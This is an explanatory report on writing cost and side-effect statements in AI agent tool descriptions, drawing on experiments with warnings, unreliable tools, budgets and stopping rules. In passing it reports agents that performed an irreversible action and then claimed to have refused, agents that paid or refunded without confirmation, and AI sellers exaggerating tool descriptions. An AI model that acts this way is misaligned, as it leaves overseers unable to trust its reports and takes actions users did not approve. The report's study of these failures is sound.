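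How a prompt words the option to stop or ask can influence which one the agent does. *The Troy Moment* (2026) compares two prompts for impossible tasks that offer the same options, including asking a person and stopping. One prompt also instructs the agent to stop if the tests it has to pass are logically flawed. A model called Fable tended to stop without asking when given that instruction, but usually asked a person before stopping when given the other prompt. Since the tasks were impossible, the comparison can't show whether the instruction would also stop useful work.

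Zhao and colleagues also tested the reverse of a warning on 13 of the earlier agents. They stated in the tool description that the action could be undone and added a tool for undoing it. Agents that had been holding back acted more often. That is reasonable if they tell the user about the second record while the action can still be undone. However, 11 of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count of two gave the user that notice in at most half of those runs. The test changed both the description and the tools, so it doesn't isolate the effect of stating that the action could be undone.

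Kovalenko and Redchych come closest to testing a side-effect label in the description itself. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on office tasks and tested it on 547 tasks in an online shop whose tools it had never seen. Before training, the model paid, cancelled or refunded without the user's confirmation 7 times. It did so 24 times after training without effect labels in the tool descriptions, and 19 times after training with them. The difference between 24 and 19 could be chance, and the two trained versions completed about the same number of tasks. The researchers also renamed tools during the training with labels, so even a larger difference could have come from the renaming.

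Another version learned from pairs of good and bad actions. It made only 5 unconfirmed calls, but completed 67% of the tasks, compared with 84% for a similar model without that training. It would have ranked best among the trained models if only harmful calls were counted.

A written rule can work better when it includes a condition the agent can check. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that damage correct work after a user falsely accuses them of a mistake. A rule requiring new, checkable evidence before any deletion or reversal cut this overcorrection from 41.9% to 13.2%. Having the harness hold back the same calls cut it to 11.9%.

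*AgentAbstain* (2026) measures both when agents act but shouldn't and when they hold back but should act. Any test of a warning should also measure both. The paper describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused, so a tester has to check the record of tool calls as well as the agent's final answer.

### What a true warning can't fix

Even an accurate warning that reaches the model may have little effect. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models tools that returned false results: a web search, a program that runs code, and a sub-agent that summarised documents. In the search test, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one throughout the results. A model asked for the current German chancellor might read that it is Olaf Scholz, who has left office.

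On average, the models included the false content in their final answers in 68.0% of cases with web search, 40.1% with the sub-agent and 35.5% with the code tool. Trusting a search engine is often sensible, since the point of searching is to learn something new, but the models adopted the false search result 56.4% of the time even on questions they could usually answer correctly without searching.

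The researchers then put labels on the false search results, not in the tool's description, and instructed six of the models to take the labels into account.

| Label on the search results | False answers adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Reliability "High" | 74.9% |
| Reliability "Low" | 70.3% |
| Reliability 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Reliability 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Source: Wikipedia | 72.4% |
| Source: X | 71.1% |

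"Low" was a true warning and reduced adoption for all six models, but only by about 5 points on average. The number 0.10 had a smaller effect. These models answered about 53% of the questions correctly without any tool, so if 0.10 meant a 10% chance of being right, they would have done much better on average by answering without the tool.

The instruction to consider labels may account for part of this small reduction. Two of the six models adopted fewer false answers with the "High" label than with no label, even though "High" was false reassurance. The instruction was the same for "Low" and "High" labels, and the difference between those two conditions was 4.6 points. The researchers labeled only false results, so the experiment doesn't show how many correct answers a model would reject if they were wrongly labeled "Low".

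The models' written reasoning suggests that they sometimes rely on false tool output despite noticing a problem. When two Qwen models adopted a false result from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content warned the user. A model could similarly write in its reasoning that a tool creates records and still call it 200 times.

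This is indirect evidence about side effects, because a reliability label helps the agent decide whether to believe a result it already has, while a side-effect warning has to work before the call. Telling the six models to compare search results with their own knowledge cut adoption of false results from 75.4% to 67.6%. It also lowered their accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%, the same drawback that some of the warnings about irreversible actions had. Telling the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls cut adoption to 70.0% without lowering accuracy. That instruction is risky for a tool with an undisclosed side effect, because each call made to check the tool can repeat the damage.

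## Writing cost statements and keeping them true

Anyone who states a cost in a tool description has to measure the true cost, decide whether the agent needs to know it, word the statement, test it, and recheck it whenever something changes. No published experiment appears to test this whole procedure. The advice below is based on the arithmetic of gains and costs and on experiments with descriptions, limits and stopping rules, none of which compares a true cost statement with a false one.

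### Measuring the cost and deciding whether to state it

The provider's price list gives only part of the cost. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that tools with no charge still account for 4–12% of the cost of a coding agent's run, because their results go back into the prompt and lead to further requests. Suppose a provider charges 40 cents for a search that returns 5,000 tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the model's first reading of the result costs 5 cents. Keeping the result in the prompt for ten more requests, at the cached rate of $1 per million, costs another 5 cents, which brings the total to 50 cents.

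A log of a few hundred real calls, with the charge, time and tokens for each, is a better source than a price list. It shows whether the provider charges for failed calls and which arguments make a call expensive. It won't show side effects, so the writer also has to read the code, or run the tool on a test account and compare the account before and after.

An agent needs to know a cost only if that cost could change a decision the agent is free to make. For example, suppose the agent treats an unstated cost as zero when using the search tool with gains spread evenly between $0 and $4. By the earlier formula, omitting a 50-cent price loses about 3 cents a task, and omitting a 5-cent price loses about 0.03 cents. Stating the price in a 30-token sentence that the harness sends with 50 requests costs about 0.15 cents at the cached rate. The sentence is well worth including for the 50-cent search,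 but for the 5-cent search it costs about five times what it saves.

Harm that is hard to undo is an exception, and the description should state it however rare it is.

### Rewriting a bad sentence

"This tool is expensive; use sparingly" is short and sounds prudent, but it gives the agent almost nothing to work with. The table turns it into a usable statement one change at a time. (The price and conditions are invented.)

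| Change | Text after the change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction | "This tool is expensive." | "Use sparingly" discourages every search, including those worth many times their price. |
| Give a number and a unit | "Each search costs 50 US cents." | The agent can compare 50 cents with a gain, but has to guess what "expensive" means. |
| Name the payer | "Each search costs the user 50 US cents." | A search can be worth its price to the user but not to a company that pays for it. |
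| Add the conditions | "Each search costs the user 50 US cents, even if it finds nothing. Repeating a search within an hour is free." | The agent might otherwise expect failed searches to be free, or avoid a repeat that costs nothing. |
| Say when the cost is worth paying | Add: "Search for facts that may have changed recently, such as prices or office-holders. Don't search for definitions or arithmetic." | Agents estimate the gain badly, so a correct price alone doesn't tell them when to search. |

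The last change needs evidence from the writer's own tasks. The writer can run a sample of them with and without the tool, as Wu and colleagues did, to see where searching helps. The advice should then name conditions the agent can check in the request. "Search when you are unsure" would depend on the model's confidence, which is often too high.

The writer of a search tool can't know how much a right answer is worth, because that depends on who uses the agent and for what. The developer who deploys the agent can state that value in the system prompt, for example, "A correct answer is worth about $10 to the user." If the tool description also gives the price of a search, the agent can compare that price with the gain from searching.

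### What better descriptions do

The finished text is several times as long as the original, and longer descriptions can have drawbacks. In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026) had three language models score the descriptions of 856 tools from 103 servers on six points, including the tool's purpose, guidelines for its use and its limitations. They call a low score a "smell", programmers' slang for a sign of poor quality. Of the descriptions, 97.1% had at least one smell, and 89.8% did not state the tool's limitations adequately. Descriptions from official servers, such as those of GitHub and PayPal, scored no better than those from volunteers.

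The researchers then had a language model rewrite the tool descriptions for a benchmark of 231 tasks, taking the limitations and examples from records of real calls. Across four agents, task success rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points and the number of steps by a median of 67.46%. Success fell in 4 of the 24 combinations of model and subject area.

The increase in steps is less certain than it looks. For three of the four models, the figures for the old descriptions come from an earlier paper. The researchers ran only Qwen3-Next-80B with both versions, and its success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.2% while its average number of steps fell by 26%. That model also received a shorter rewrite than the others, without examples or explanations of the parameters. The extra steps in the other models could therefore come from the longer text or from differences between the two sets of runs.

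The drops in success are also weak evidence of harm. The published percentages are consistent with subject areas of 19 to 55 tasks, and in three of the four cases the agent solved only one task fewer. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 solved 10 of 55 web-search tasks instead of 15, but the two runs used different search services.

A stronger reason to test each rewrite is that a description that reads better may make the agent do worse. The quality scores rose to nearly the maximum on every point, yet in six combinations success didn't change at all. Which parts of a description helped also depended on the task. GPT-4.1 solved 67.5% of the finance tasks with descriptions that gave only the purpose and guidelines, compared with 57.5% with the full versions. On tasks about places and routes, it solved 20% with the short form and 31% with the full versions. An improved description therefore needs its own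 test on the model and tasks it will serve, and so does a new cost sentence, since the study didn't test prices separately.

### Keeping the text and the fact together

Strands Agents' *strands.vended_tools.sleep.types*, a page of documentation for a toolkit for building agents, shows one way to keep a description from going out of date. The tool makes an agent pause, and a function builds its description from the configured maximum duration, which is 60 seconds by default. The maximum is also the longest pause the tool accepts, so raising it to 300 seconds changes the limit and the text together. The same method would work for a price:

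```python
PRICE_CENTS = 50

def search_description(price_cents):
    return (
        "Search the web. Each search costs the user "
        f"{price_cents} US cents, even if it finds nothing."
    )
```

This ensures that the description matches the setting, but both will be wrong if the provider raises its price and nobody changes `PRICE_CENTS`. A harness can reduce that risk by reading the price from the provider's published list or from recent charges.

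Changing a description during a session can also be expensive. Tool definitions usually come near the start of the prompt, and the provider's cache covers only the text up to the first change. In the 100,000-token conversation from the waiting example, changing a price in a description would raise the cost of the next request from 10 cents to about $1.25.

Figures that change often therefore belong at the end of the prompt. The Budget Tracker in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* gives the agent a short spending guide at the start, then adds the used and remaining budget for each tool at every turn. A harness could add current prices in the same place or in each tool's result, but the agent would still need a starting price for its first call. In Liu and colleagues' set-up, each request includes a fresh list of the available tools and their current prices. This is enough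 for short tasks, but not if a price changes during the task.

A third approach is to revise descriptions using records of past calls. Hallinan and colleagues had a second model do this and got their best results when the original text was nearly empty. With meaningless tool names and no documentation, GPT-5 completed 80% of simple function-calling tasks after the rewriting, compared with 44% for an earlier method. When the descriptions were accurate but left out the parameters, the rewriting raised its success rate from zero to 86%, close to the 95% it reached with perfect documentation. The rewriting added almost nothing when the parameter names were already there.

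The method worked poorly when results gave only indirect evidence about a tool. In one test, the agent chose among three chess programs of different strengths. With accurate descriptions it always picked the strongest, but with the learned descriptions it did so only 29% of the time, compared with 25% before any rewriting. The agent still played somewhat better, because a weaker program is often good enough against a weak opponent. In the search test with the most tools, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 21.8% to 22.1%, compared with 27.8% with perfect documentation.

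None of these tests involved prices. If the harness records each charge, a short script can calculate the average price and insert it, with less risk of error than a model writing the number from memory. A model is more useful for revising the advice on when a call is worth its cost, because no setting contains that advice. Someone should still check what the model writes. In the study by Hasan and colleagues, a model listed a contradiction in the tool's own documentation as one of the limitations, which gave the agent no usable information.

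### Stating a cost or enforcing a limit

An agent can overspend even after reading an accurate, current price. A harness can block calls that exceed a limit or enforce a rule about when to stop. In their experiment with failing search tools, Zhang and colleagues tested the same stopping rule in the prompt and in the harness. In one condition, the prompt told the agent to answer after five useless results in a row and said it could answer from memory. In another, the harness removed every action except answering after the fifth such result. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly, averaged over six patterns of failure.

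| Model | No rule | Rule stated | Rule enforced | Rule enforced and action limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 20.6% | 23.7% | 37.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 26.7% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 43.9% | 47.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 52.6% | 57.2% | 57.8% |

Stating the rule changed success by less than 2 points in every model, while enforcing it added 2.6 to 6.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B often answered too early, which a rule about stopping can't prevent. It improved most when the rule was enforced and the prompt also stated how many actions it had.

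The enforced rule handles late recoveries badly. In most of these tests, a failing search tool recovered after at most three bad results, if it recovered at all, so a threshold of five was reasonable. If a tool recovered on the sixth search, the harness would make the agent answer just before the search worked. The researchers expect real tools to need their own thresholds.

A plain cap on spending is easier to build but can do more damage. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) studied agents that repair programs, and separately varied whether the harness enforced a cap and whether the prompt mentioned it. Enforcing the cap without mentioning it cut the tokens per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179, but the agents solved 20 percentage points fewer tasks. Even at $50 per million tokens, the saving is about 63 cents per solved task. If each repair is worth $10, the lost repairs cost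 $2 per attempted task.

Telling these agents their budget worked no better than adding a sentence with no relevant content, which raised the share of solved tasks by 7.2 points over adding no sentence. However, the caps allowed only one or two attempts, so the agents had little to plan. A stated budget may be more useful in a task that allows fifty calls.

A separate stopping rule can set a different limit for each task. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, trained a small program that decides how many tools to offer the agent before it starts. The program receives a list of tools ranked by relevance and works down it. If it looks only one tool ahead, it should add the next tool *j* when

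(*V*with *j* − *V*without *j*) / *c*ⱼ ≥ λ,

where *V* is the expected value of the task with the tools chosen, *c*ⱼ is the tool's cost, and λ converts cost into task value. Suppose λ is 0.12. A tool that adds 0.30 to the expected value and costs 3 units falls short, at 0.10 per unit. A tool that adds 0.20 and costs 1 unit passes. A ranking by relevance alone would put the first tool ahead of the second. The trained program also looks further down the list, because a tool may be useful only together with a later one.

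On 67 customer-service tasks, the program offered the agent an average of 4.4 of the 7 lookup tools. The agent completed 67% of the tasks, compared with 58% when it had all seven, though the difference could be due to chance. This shows that the agent could do without some tools, but not that it made fewer calls.

The program chooses the tools before the agent has seen any result, so it can't later add one that turns out to be necessary. Removing one required tool cut success from 67% to 24%. The program also learns from tasks whose required tools someone has already marked. A simple threshold on relevance divided by cost needs far less preparation and did about as well in some settings.

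The cost needs to be accurate even when a harness enforces the budget. If the harness deducts 50 cents for a call that actually costs $3, the agent can spend $60 on a $10 budget.

### Testing every edit

Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, shows how one line in a prompt can do harm that testing misses. On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task required more detail. The company had tested the line for several weeks and found no loss of quality in its evaluations.

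After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure what each one did, this time with a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company took the line out on 20 April. Anthropic says the line did harm in combination with other changes to the prompt, and it doesn't give the number of tasks behind the 3%. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to this system prompt. It also adds a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable.

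A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that worked before. Part of the test for a cost statement can be an ordinary program that runs every day without a model. It reads the prompt exactly as the harness sends it, finds the price, and compares it with the average charge over the past week. If the two differ by more than, say, 10%, the program alerts whoever maintains the description.

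Testing the agent's behaviour takes more work:

- Choose some tasks where the agent should call the tool and some where it shouldn't, because of either the cost or a side effect.
- Run the old text twice, then the new text and a version with a neutral sentence in place of the cost.
- For each task, record the calls, the result, the number of steps and the spending at the true cost.
- Decide in advance which changes would stop the release, such as a drop in success or an unapproved deletion.

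Hasan and colleagues built a program that swaps tool descriptions while the agent runs, without changing the server's code, which makes it easier to compare descriptions. One run of their whole benchmark used 200 to 300 million tokens and cost $75 to $600 per model.

Detecting a small drop in task success takes many test tasks. Suppose that after an edit, 5% of all tasks go from solved to failed and 2% go from failed to solved. Detecting this 3-point net loss takes about 610 tasks, by the same calculation that gave 85 tasks for a 15-point change in call rate. A team that can run only 100 tasks can still catch a large change in calls or spending, and can release the edit to a few users first.

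The behavioural test should also run whenever the model, the tool's code, the tools listed alongside it or the layout of the prompt changes, because in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, just moving a description changed call rates.

### Exaggerating a cost on purpose

If agents call tools too often, a developer might overstate the price to discourage calls. There is some evidence of waste to justify discouraging them. In *ToolGate*'s experiments on image tasks, 78.3% of calls didn't change the answer the agent would have given at that moment, though some may have helped later.

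In theory, a false price could fully correct for an agent's false estimate of what it gains from a tool call. Suppose the agent estimates every gain at three times its real value. If a call costs 50 cents but the cost listed in the tool description is $1.50, the agent calls the tool exactly when the real gain exceeds 50 cents, as it should.

The possible benefit of a false price is small compared with the risk. If gains are spread evenly between $0 and $4, giving this agent the true price loses only about 1.4 cents a task, because the extra calls it makes are almost worth making. If the developer later switches to a model that estimates gains correctly but leaves the false price in place, the new model skips every search that gains between 50 cents and $1.50. That loses an average of 12.5 cents a task, about nine times as much.

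The false number also affects other decisions. An agent with a $10 budget would plan for 6 searches instead of 20, and might tell the user that it had spent $9 when it had spent $3.

An agent may also notice that a stated cost is false. It could then ignore that cost, or give less weight to other statements in the prompt, including true warnings about deletion. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility with exaggerated costs. Models sometimes notice that tool output is false and use it anyway, so noticing a false cost might change their behavior less than one would expect.

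People and other programs rely on the same text. A server's description may go to many harnesses, whose developers would have to guess which prices are real if some were false. *Toolflation* (2026) shows that untrue descriptions can spread when agents write them to compete for customers. In all 20 of its simulated markets, the sellers' descriptions came to claim more kinds of data than the vendors' originals. In the worst case, with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, about half of what a description claimed was missing from the tool's output. The problem became mild when an added sentence asked sellers to claim only what their tools return. These sellers exaggerated benefits, and a seller has more reason to understate a price than to inflate it, so this is only indirect evidence about false costs.

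A developer who wants an agent to search less can discourage searches without misstating the price: "Each search costs the user 50 US cents. When deciding whether to search, count it as $1.50, because searches here often add little." The agent applies the same threshold as it would if the description falsely gave the price as $1.50, but it has the true price for its budget and its report to the user. Someone who later changes the model can also see that $1.50 is a correction and test whether the new model needs it.
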